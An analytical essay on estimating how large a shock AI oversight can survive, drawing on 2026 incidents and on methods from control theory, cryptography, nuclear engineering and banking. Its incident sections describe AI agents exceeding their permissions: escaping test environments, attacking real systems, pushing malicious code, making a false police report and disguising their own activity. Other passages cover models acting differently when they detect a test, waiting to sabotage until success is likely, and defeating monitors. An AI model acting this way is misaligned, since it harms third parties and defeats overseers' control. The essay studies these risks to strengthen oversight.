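The efficient way to find a boundary is repeated halving. Five shocks are enough to locate a threshold that could lie anywhere between 0 and 100 points to within about 3 points, but on average half of them cross it. If a crossing is irreversible, the search ends with the first one. An organisation that loses control after a 50-point shock has learned that its margin was less than 50 points, but it has no oversight system left to test for a more precise figure.

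Even when people can reverse a failure, they can rarely repeat it exactly. After an incident in September 2026, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and to start a new run with better alignment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That is a sensible repair, but any later test will be of a different model under different safeguards.

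The threshold would move even without repairs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in October 2026 that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee these models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI adds that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. People are also growing more dependent on the systems they oversee. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. This would let the safeguards grow with the models, as OpenAI intends, but it would also increase that dependence.

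A careful measurement near the threshold would be several models out of date by the time it ended. In the toy model, recovery from a shock just inside the threshold took about 19 months, so an observer would need more than a year to be sure that such a shock was survivable. AISI published results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and on GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger OpenAI model, on 1 December.

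### Models that recognise a test

An AI system may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it affects any estimate of the margin based on how models respond to staged shocks.

Awareness of being tested has risen from one model to the next. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at knowing when it was under test, and that Mythos Preview appeared more aware than Claude Opus 4.6, which came between them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting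 shutdown and working with high autonomy, where evidence about control matters most.

A simple calculation shows why the spikes matter more than the average. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share w of the tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour is (1 − w)p. With w at 29%, testers see 71% of the true rate, which is a tolerable error. With w at 95% they see a twentieth of it. (To consider that a situation might be a test is weaker than to recognise it as one, so Anthropic's 29% is not an estimate of w.)

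It is less clear how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. Upstox, an Indian stockbroking platform with a news section, reported that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic concluded that it could still learn about important problems, partly because it also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot use. Testers can also make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work sessions that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real ones. But when AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated test environment in April 2026, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures.

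A model could also pass a perfectly realistic test by waiting. AISI found no sabotage of research in three earlier Anthropic models, but notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the tests might not catch this. This is the worst case for estimating the margin, because such a model would behave well after every small shock and exploit the first one large enough to disable its monitors.

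The newest evidence is ambiguous. In a cyber evaluation in July 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people, and newer models later behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If training explains the improvement, oversight now has less to withstand, but if test awareness explains it, oversight's safety margin has not grown.

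### Today's models as stand-ins

The shock researchers most want to measure is often a model that does not exist yet, so they have to test current models instead. The results can fail to hold even for the next model. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and switched off the tested models' cyber safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did not break into the network in any attempt, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. Tests with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have suggested that such a network could contain an AI agent, even though the next model could break in.

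Behaviour is no easier to extrapolate than ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in fully simulated tests. By contrast, the models that followed Mythos 5 appeared to improve, so a trend fitted to either case would have predicted the other wrongly.

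Even for an existing model, tests can show that an ability is present but not that it is absent, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. AISI has found, for instance, that measured ability changes when testers let an agent use more computing power. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what the model can do, and so an upper bound on the margin. If they suggest that oversight could survive a model twice as capable as the present one, but they underestimate the present one, part of that margin has already been used up.

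### Tests that crossed a boundary in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show that a test can itself cross a boundary. The boundaries crossed were local, such as the edge of a test environment or the limits of a task, and people regained control each time.

In July, OpenAI agents working on cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Transformer noted that OpenAI had considered the test environment "highly isolated". METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, halted the tests, and linked the activity to the attack a day later.

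OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its leading training runs, which it had judged riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. After the attack it paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety. Besides the attack, OpenAI was responding to evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy.

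In the next incident, on 20 September, an internal research model that OpenAI was training without access to the live internet reached a public chatbot outside the company. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring did raise an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and TechSpot reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

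Under a standard OpenAI set in August, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. By that standard, OpenAI noticed the problem in good time but stopped it about two hours late. It then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, until it had confirmed the repair and done further adversarial testing. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months and that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

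In late July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off safeguards, a trade-off it had judged acceptable for earlier models. According to its own *Incident Report* (2026), AISI did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour.

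AISI disabled internal access to the most capable models and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most evaluation work around 1 October, about nine weeks later, after making the changes described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), including monitoring each run as it happens. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew the same lesson, warning that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

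The AISI runs also show a problem with estimating basin stability by sampling. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, against one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These results can't be treated as failure rates of 21% and 3% with the usual standard errors, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material that later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents had already broken the assumption of independence on a larger scale. When trials can affect one another, a hundred of them may provide little more information than a handful.

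After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs and found its first incidents, in which some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). TechSpot reports that three organisations were affected. If each case came from one run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 98% chance of containing none of them.

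A wider set of cases followed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round restrictions on data. The company had allowed live web access during internal evaluations, evidently expecting Claude to respect such limits. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal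 Tests* (2026).

### What recoverable failures reveal

Capable organisations misjudged where their own boundaries lay, and they erred in the unsafe direction. We can't tell from these cases how often such errors happen, because nobody files an incident report when a boundary holds. But the cases weaken any claim about the margin that rests on an untested assumption, for example that a shutdown mechanism will work when needed.

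The incidents are much weaker evidence about the larger threshold. Since people regained control, the shocks lay inside the basin, at least with the responses that the organisations used. That gives a lower bound on the largest shock that oversight can survive in some direction, but not on the smallest shock that would defeat it. This difference matters because the agents were mostly trying to finish their tasks. Anthropic found that its models never strayed from the exercises they were given and never tried to hide the evidence. At AISI, one agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but none tried to break into the institute's own systems. An AI system that aimed to disable its overseers would push in a different direction, where a much smaller shock would perhaps be enough to defeat oversight.

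AISI's remark that the margin between failure and success was "narrow" in several cases refers to how close the agents came to doing harm. Human vigilance, rather than any reliable technical barrier, stopped them. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, people outside AISI might have suffered, but the institute could still have ended the runs. A system can therefore come close to causing serious damage while remaining far from a permanent loss of human control.

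The pauses also don't work as early-warning signs. OpenAI took 11 days to resume training in October, and AISI took about nine weeks to resume most of its evaluations, but they were repairing different faults, and each decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Even OpenAI's own two halts can't be compared to tell whether its recovery is slowing, because they covered different work.

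The pauses make response plans that rely on pausing research or training more credible than they were at the start of 2026. Barrett and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that managers would take a valuable AI system offline, but OpenAI did so twice within three months, at what it called great cost and delay to its research, and AISI stopped work that is central to its purpose. There is no such evidence for plans that rely on switching off a service that customers need every day.

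## Ways to estimate the threshold from the safe side

Organisations can narrow down the threshold without pushing real oversight past it. Some methods give a lower bound, a shock size below which oversight is sure to recover. Others give an upper bound, the size of a specific shock that would defeat oversight. The smallest shock that would defeat it lies between the two. The table lists seven methods, most of them from other fields. The oversight figures in the examples below are all invented.

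| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a simulation | A model of oversight and a set of possible shocks | The smallest fatal shock that the search finds | Overstates the margin |
| Proving a region safe | Equations, or limits on how fast things can go wrong | Conditions from which recovery is certain | Understates the margin |
| Breaking a smaller copy | Weak versions that people can afford to break, and a rule for scaling up | An extrapolated threshold | Either way, depending on the rule |
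| Testing the parts | A failure curve for each part and a diagram of how failures combine | A high-confidence margin for the whole | Understates for single parts, overstates where parts interact |
| Reverse stress testing | A definition of failure | The mildest plausible scenario that leads to it | Overstates, because people miss milder scenarios |
| Drills | Small deliberate shocks | A list of survivable shocks and a recovery curve | Understates as a bound; either way if extrapolated |
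| Near misses and expert judgement | Records of real shocks, and experts' estimates | A best guess with a range | Overstates if experts are overconfident |

### Searching a simulation

The directed search described earlier ends with a shock that is fatal in the model, so the smallest fatal shock in the model is that size or smaller. Klinshov and colleagues acknowledge that a search is not guaranteed to find the smallest one. If 5% of starting points lead to it, 60 random starts have about a 95% chance of finding it. If only one in 1,000 does, the same chance requires about 3,000 starts.

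Klinshov and colleagues also offer two shortcuts. When conditions change slightly, the weakest spot usually moves only slightly, so a search can start from the previous answer. In their pendulum example, this cut the computing time about fivefold. In a network, analysts can find the weak spots of each part separately, then strengthen the connections between the parts in the model step by step and track how the weak spots move. An analyst could model review teams this way, first as independent and then as increasingly reliant on one another's staff.

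In the networks that Klinshov and colleagues simulated, stronger connections at first made a part harder to dislodge. Beyond a certain strength, they made it more vulnerable to shocks in the opposite direction. If review teams behave similarly, sharing more staff could widen the margin up to a point and then narrow it.

A simulation also has to run long enough. Kerswell and colleagues show that short runs make the jump that marks the threshold less sharp. In the toy model with a = 0.4 and r = 1 per month, runs that start at 41% and 39% coverage are at about 42% and 38% after three months, although the first will eventually recover fully and the second will collapse.

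Morr and colleagues have released free software that computes the minimal critical shock, basin stability and recovery times together, so an analyst who has a model can get these numbers fairly easily. Getting the model right is much harder, because a search covers only the shocks and connections included in the model. Before September 2026, OpenAI assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet. A simulation built on that assumption would have shown an infinite margin against escape by that route.

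### Proving a region safe

Control engineers can sometimes prove that a system will recover from every condition in some region. They look for a Lyapunov function V, which gives each condition a number, like its height above the valley floor. V is zero at the controlled state and positive everywhere else. Suppose that the region where V is below some level c is bounded, and that

dV/dt < 0 whenever 0 < V < c.

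Every path that starts in this region goes downhill until it reaches the controlled state, so the whole region lies inside the basin.

In the toy model, let y = 1 − x be the gap in coverage and let V = y². Then

dV/dt = −2r·y²(1 − y)(1 − a − y),

which is negative for every gap between 0 and 1 − a. An analyst does not need to know a exactly to use this. If a lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, the proof covers any gap below 50 points, even if a drifts within that range during the recovery. The real margin could be as large as 70 points, so the bound may be well short of it, but it errs in the safe direction.

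With more variables, the size of the region we can prove safe depends heavily on the choice of V. Suppose two independent teams can lose up to 60 and 20 points of coverage, so the true basin is a 60-by-20 rectangle. If V is the sum of the squared gaps, the largest region we can prove safe with it is a quarter-circle of radius 20, which covers about 26% of the rectangle. Dividing each gap by that team's margin before squaring raises the figure to 79%.

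A poorly chosen Lyapunov function can fail to prove that any shock is safe. In Kerswell and colleagues' two-variable example, the system recovers from every shock of size less than 1, but squared distance from the stable state fails as a Lyapunov function because some tiny disturbances grow before they die away. Klinshov and colleagues note that constructing a Lyapunov function for a particular system is often impractical. An analyst who fails to find one therefore learns very little about whether the system is safe.

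The proof also applies only to the model's equations, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a team whose reviewers tire in a way the model omits.

### Breaking a smaller copy

Cryptographers judge the strength of codes that nobody can yet break by breaking smaller ones. RSA encryption is secure only while attackers cannot factor a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers factor challenge numbers of increasing size and compare them with the keys in use. SciTechDaily quotes Nadia Heninger, a member of one record-setting team, as saying that regular records are needed to update the recommended key sizes. Current practice is to use keys of at least 2,048 bits, although some systems still use 1,024.

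Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020, according to Gudipati (2026) in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that a key of that size is about as strong as a 74-bit key in an ordinary cipher, where each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. PostQuantum.com reported that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number 16 days after Lu.

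A record of 896 bits reveals something about larger keys because cryptographers know roughly how the work grows. With the best known method for ordinary computers, the number of steps needed to factor N is roughly

exp(1.92·(ln N)^(1/3)·(ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this estimate, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times as much. The smaller key has little margin, and the larger one has an enormous margin unless someone finds a better method. A public record also shows only what someone has achieved openly, so treating the next size up as safe may overstate the margin.

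Dates are much harder to predict than the amount of work factoring takes, and extrapolating from past records can put them too early or too late. When researchers factored a 768-bit number in 2009, ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition* extrapolated from earlier records that 1,024-bit keys would be similarly vulnerable within a decade. By February 2020 the record was only 829 bits. Extrapolating that slower pace, about six bits a year, would have put the 896-bit record in 2031, but it came five years earlier.

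For oversight, the equivalent is a small copy of the system that its owners break on purpose. In the earlier backlog example, a team that can check 100 pieces a day and receives 80 has a threshold of 400 unchecked pieces. A copy a tenth of the size has a threshold of 40, so multiplying by ten gives the large team's threshold. But suppose the large team spends 5% of its time on coordination that the small one does not need. Its spare capacity falls from 20 pieces a day to 15, and its threshold falls from 400 to 300. Multiplying the small copy's threshold by ten would then give an estimate that is a third too high.

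### Testing the parts

Nuclear engineers have to judge how strong an earthquake a power station would survive, and they cannot shake a working reactor until it breaks. They estimate a fragility curve for each part, which gives its probability of failure at each level of shaking, and then combine the curves. Salmon and Whittaker (2015), in *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragilty Analysis*, describe the standard model, in which the capacity of a part is

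A = median × εR × εU.

The factor εR stands for randomness, such as the differences between one earthquake and the next. The factor εU stands for uncertainty about the median itself, which better data could reduce. The logarithms of both factors follow bell curves, with standard deviations βR and βU. The high-confidence margin is then

median × exp(−1.65(βR + βU)).

At this level of shaking, engineers are 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 5%. Averaged over their uncertainty, the probability of failure is about 1%.

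Suppose people judge that oversight has an even chance of failing if AI capability jumps tenfold on some stated scale, with βR = 0.24 and βU = 0.32. The exponent is −0.924 and the multiplier 0.40, so the high-confidence margin is about a fourfold jump. Uncertainty (βU) lowers the estimate from 10 to 5.9, the value that people are 95% sure the true median exceeds. Randomness (βR) lowers it from 5.9 to about 4. If the true median were 5.9, a fourfold jump would still defeat oversight about one time in 20.

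The two β values come from work on earthquakes. Salmon and Whittaker give 0.24 for variation in ground motion and quote 0.3 to 0.5 as the usual range for the two sources combined. In the example, the combined value is √(0.24² + 0.32²) = 0.40. A βU of 0.32 means being 90% sure that the true median lies between about 6 and 17, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about AI oversight. With a βU of 1, the range widens to 1.9 to 52, and the high-confidence margin drops to a 1.3-fold jump. Once βU passes about 1.16, the margin falls below 1, and the formula no longer gives high confidence that oversight can handle even the present model.

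To combine the parts, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of which failures together cause the whole to fail. Under a rule described by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the whole has the lowest of the parts' margins if any one failure is enough, and the highest if all of them must happen. Suppose oversight fails if people cannot notice what an AI system does, cannot correct it or cannot stop it, and they fail to notice only if both an automated monitor and human reviewers miss it. If the monitor can survive a threefold jump, the reviewers a fivefold one, correction a sixfold one and the stop mechanism a fourfold one, then noticing has a margin of 5, the higher of 3 and 5. Oversight as a whole has a margin of 4, the lowest of 5, 6 and 4.

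The rule can leave out much of the risk. Salmon and Whittaker simulated a component that could fail in either of two ways, such as a battery rack whose anchors might pull out or whose columns might buckle. When the median strengths were within 5% of each other and the correlation was 0.4, the weaker mode alone accounted for only 76% of the failure risk. At a correlation of 0.9, it accounted for 91%. They found that engineers can safely ignore the second mode if its median strength is more than twice that of the first. Oversight probably has many more than two ways to fail. If ten independent parts each have a 1% chance of failing at a fourfold jump, and oversight fails when any one of them does, the rule still gives a margin of 4, but the chance that oversight fails is nearly 10%.

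Correlation also matters for backups. Two monitors that each miss 10% of serious faults will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 10% if they always miss the same faults. The IAEA reports that even nuclear engineers have very little data on correlated failures. They usually deal with this by running the calculation twice, once with full correlation and once with none, to see how much the answer changes. An organisation could do the same for its monitors, and should be wary of a margin that holds only if errors are independent.

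Nuclear margin assessments are conservative by design, but they can still miss a class of accident. Ravindra and Budnitz examined two American power stations in *Derivation of Seismic Risk Estimates from Seismic Margin Assessments* and found that the most common kind of assessment does not systematically identify accidents in which earthquake damage combines with human error or an unrelated fault. After an earthquake, operators may face extra work, stress and unreliable instruments, so the IAEA advises analysts to reconsider how likely operators are to make mistakes. A surge of faulty AI work would put reviewers in a similar position. If analysts measured reviewers' error rates on a quiet day, the combined margin they calculated would be too high.

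### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts with the damage and works back to a cause. Banks use it to find scenarios that an ordinary stress test, which calculates the damage from a chosen shock, would leave out. In Britain, the banking regulator's rule *Reverse Stress Testing* (PRA, 2015) requires banks to test their business plans "to failure". They must identify circumstances that would make the plan unviable, judge how likely these are, and act if the risk is unacceptable.

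Failure needs to be defined carefully. *What is reverse stress testing*, guidance from the accountancy body ICAEW, points out that a collapse in market confidence can finish a business long before it is technically insolvent. Oversight could similarly fail while every monitor still works, because managers might stop acting on alerts after months of false alarms. ICAEW also warns that it is not enough to stretch the assumptions of an existing forecast until it breaks, because failure may come from something the forecast leaves out.

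An AI company could start a reverse test from the outcome "nobody can stop our coding agents within an hour" and, in an afternoon of discussion, work out how it could happen. For example, the automatic shutdown fails, as it did at OpenAI in September 2026, the engineer on call doesn't have permission to stop the agents by hand, and the only colleague who does is on a long flight. If the company has 40 people in oversight, this scenario requires only one software fault and the absence of one person, or 2.5% of the oversight staff. A drill that removed one person at random would have a 1 in 40 chance of picking that colleague, and even then it would miss the problem if the automatic shutdown worked.

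The result is an upper bound on the margin if the scenario would defeat oversight. Analysts also need a scale for comparing how severe scenarios are, such as probability or, for attacks, cost.

A reverse stress test can make an institution look safer than it is. For ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), 110 banks each had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would cut their ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets by at least three percentage points, which would be a severe loss but not a collapse. The banks needed shocks of very different sizes to reach that target. ECB Banking Supervision points out that a bank that needs an implausibly large shock may have low risks, or its model may respond too little to bad news. An AI company whose analysts could imagine only far-fetched ways to lose control would face the same ambiguity.

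Some banks were also too optimistic about how they would recover. For example, 40% planned to sell loan portfolios or other assets, which is much harder when many banks are selling at once. AI companies could make the same mistake if their recovery plans all rely on hiring the same few specialists after an incident that affects the whole industry. The exercise did not let banks assume any new government support, and an AI company could likewise exclude from its plan any help that nobody has yet promised.

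### Drills, near misses and expert judgement

A drill that ends in recovery gives a lower bound on the threshold, but only for shocks of that kind. Repeated drills also put an upper limit on the share of shocks that are fatal. If an organisation draws 20 independent shocks from a stated distribution and recovers from all of them, the fatal share could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 drills, all ending in recovery. Staff who know a drill is coming may prepare for it, so unannounced drills give a fairer result.

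It is tempting to fit a curve to the recoveries and extend it to larger shocks. In the toy model, a gap y closes at the proportional rate r(1 − y)(1 − a − y). Let ρ be the rate at a gap of 10 points divided by the rate at a very small gap. The unknown r cancels out, leaving

a = (0.81 − ρ)/(0.9 − ρ).

A ratio of 0.75 gives a = 0.4 and a margin of 60 points. If the organisation measures 0.70 instead, the estimated margin falls to 45 points, and if it measures 0.80, the margin rises to 90. An error of less than 7% in the ratio can cut the estimate by a quarter or raise it by half. The calculation also assumes that the toy model's curve holds all the way to the threshold, which cannot be confirmed with small shocks. The lower bound from a drill is therefore much more trustworthy than the extrapolation.

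Near misses can provide information about shocks too large to stage. According to SGH's *Equipment Capacities from Earthquake Experience Data for Use in Fragility Calculations* (2019), the Electric Power Research Institute has used its database of earthquake records, which spans four decades, to refine its estimates of how much shaking equipment can take. A similar database for AI oversight would need to include the shocks that caused no trouble.

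A survived shock can be combined with expert judgement. In the case above where experts put the median at a tenfold jump, the high-confidence margin was only 1.3-fold with βU = 1. If oversight then survives a real threefold jump, medians below about 3 become very unlikely, and the value that experts are 95% sure the median exceeds rises from 1.9 to about 3.7. After the allowance for randomness, the high-confidence margin is about 2.5-fold. It stays below threefold because surviving a shock once does not guarantee surviving it again.

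A group of experts can easily settle on the view of its most confident member, so organisers can ask each expert separately for a median and a range. They can also test the experts on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the results of next month's drills. Ranges that are too narrow do the most harm. If experts give a βU of 0.32 when 1 would reflect their actual uncertainty, the high-confidence margin rises from 1.3-fold to fourfold without any new evidence.

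Expert estimates also cover only what the experts were asked about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used a panel's estimates of how often reactor pipes break to choose a baseline break size for its rules. Its staff then adjusted that size for causes the panel had not explicitly addressed, including earthquakes. The organisers of a panel on AI oversight should at least ask whether the experts allowed for AI systems that try to avoid detection.

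### When the system under test adapts

Barrett and colleagues note that traditional hazard analysis has worked best where accidents trace back to broken components, in systems that are mostly predictable and do not learn or develop new capabilities. AI systems may not meet these conditions. Unlike a reactor pump, they may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, and unlike an earthquake, they may target the weakest component.

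This difference weakens part-by-part testing the most. The allowance for randomness assumes that a shock of a given size comes once and that luck decides the outcome. An AI system trying to defeat its overseers might try repeatedly. In the pessimistic case above, where the true median is 5.9, each attempt after a fourfold jump has about a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is then about 64%.

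The rule for backups also becomes unsafe. In the fault tree, people could notice problems after a capability jump of up to fivefold because the reviewers could still catch what the automated monitor missed. Suppose a model three times as capable can write a false explanation that fools both. The margin for noticing then falls from 5 to 3, which is below the margin for the stop mechanism, so the margin for oversight as a whole also falls to 3. Fault trees are still useful for showing where a single trick could defeat several safeguards.

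Smaller copies have a different weakness, because a weak AI model may lack the ability that would make a stronger one dangerous, such as recognising tests. Results could look reassuring at every size researchers try and then change abruptly. Factoring contests avoid this problem because a contest number is no easier to factor than one of the same size in a real key. Scaled-down tests of AI oversight are more reliable for studying the human side, such as how backlogs grow.

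Drills and near misses give much weaker evidence about how an AI system would respond to a shock than about staffing. A drill in which half the reviewers stay at home gives good evidence about staffing even if the AI system knows about it, provided that the system does not exploit the gap later. Experts can allow for the system adapting, but they have hardly any past cases against which to check their estimates.

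Reverse stress testing is more reliable because it does not depend on how an AI system behaves in a test. Analysts can assume that the system looks for the easiest route to failure. They may still miss a route that a more capable system would find, so the upper bound is still valid but could be too high.

Simulations and proofs can also handle an adaptive system if analysts treat it as an opponent. A search should choose the AI system's actions along with the shock, instead of fixing its behaviour in advance, and a proof should hold for every action available to the system. In the toy model with a = 0.4 and r = 1 per month, suppose an AI system can at any time reduce coverage by up to 5 points a month. Recovery is then certain only from above 61% coverage, not 40%, and coverage may return only to about 88%. The guaranteed margin shrinks from 60 points to 39 when starting from full coverage,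 and to 27 if the system has already reduced coverage to 88%. If the system can remove more than about 6.6 points a month, no starting level is safe.

This guarantee depends entirely on the limit of 5 points a month. Past behaviour is a poor basis for that limit, because an adaptive system could behave well until it had a reason not to. A better basis is a technical restriction that the organisation has tried hard to get round, such as requiring two people to approve any change the system makes to its own monitoring.

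## How large a jump in AI capability oversight can survive

In the fragility example, oversight could handle a fourfold jump in AI capability with high confidence, but "fourfold" has no meaning without a scale for measuring capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, acknowledges that no single measure captures long-term improvement objectively. Researchers and companies use several measures, and each leaves out something that matters for oversight.

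### Units for a capability jump

Elo ratings, best known from chess, turn win rates into distances. A player who leads by d points should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to everyone changes no prediction. Someone therefore has to fix a zero. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which rates AI agents trained by trial and reward, gives zero to an agent that acts at random. For chatbots, researchers often take ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes partly reflect what people like, and few visitors ask for anything that resembles deceiving a monitor.

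Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is useful because a company knows it before training starts. But developers also learn to get more from the same hardware, so company policies often use effective compute, which counts a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of compute. Neither measures what a model can do. In the study of trained agents, ratings rose by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, but the researchers had to fit that number to data from each environment.

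*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) notes that a system gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in compute if it spends the compute on independent attempts. If one system makes ten attempts and an equally good one makes a single attempt, the best of the eleven comes from the first system ten times out of eleven, which is what a 400-point lead means. This applies to compute spent on doing a task, and compute spent on training may add more or fewer points.

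Benchmark indices combine many tests into one score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step. The scores are fairly imprecise. Epoch AI gives one of those first models, o1-mini, a 90% range about 5 points wide, or four months of progress at the faster rate. An average over many tests can also hide a leap in the one skill that would defeat a monitor.

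Task length is an easier measure of capability to picture. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a checkpoint at the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Task length should be reported with a success rate, because a model that completes such tasks half the time differs greatly from one that almost never fails. It is also a poor measure of skills that take little time to use, such as writing a convincing false explanation.

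OpenAI favours perplexity. Language models learn by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is a model's average surprise at text it has not seen before:

L = −(1/N)·Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.91 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so labs should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.

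Perplexity misses whatever a model gains after this first stage of training. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a far weaker model almost three years older, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Labs also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 1,000 units. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their scores per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to any shared limit than they are. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but labs would still have to agree on which text to use.

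### Oversight as a game between unequal players

None of these units directly measures the ability to escape oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to relate this to models' general ability. They had pairs of language models play games in which one, the Guard, tries to keep control and the other, the Houdini, tries to get round it. They used the win rates to give each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, then compared these ratings with the model's Chatbot Arena score, their measure of general ability.

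They expected a line in three parts. Below some level of general ability x₁, a model cannot play the game at all and its rating stays flat. Above a higher level x₂, it already plays as well as the game allows and its rating is flat again. In between, the rating rises steadily:

E(x) = E₁ + α·[max(0, x − x₁) − max(0, x − x₂)].

The slope α is the number of rating points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

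The slopes differed considerably across the four oversight games. In Mafia, a party game in which a group looks for a hidden opponent, ratings rose with general ability in both roles, but faster for the group. In Debate, where a judge decides which of two arguing models is right, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Wargames, in which a model role-plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, showed much the same pattern.

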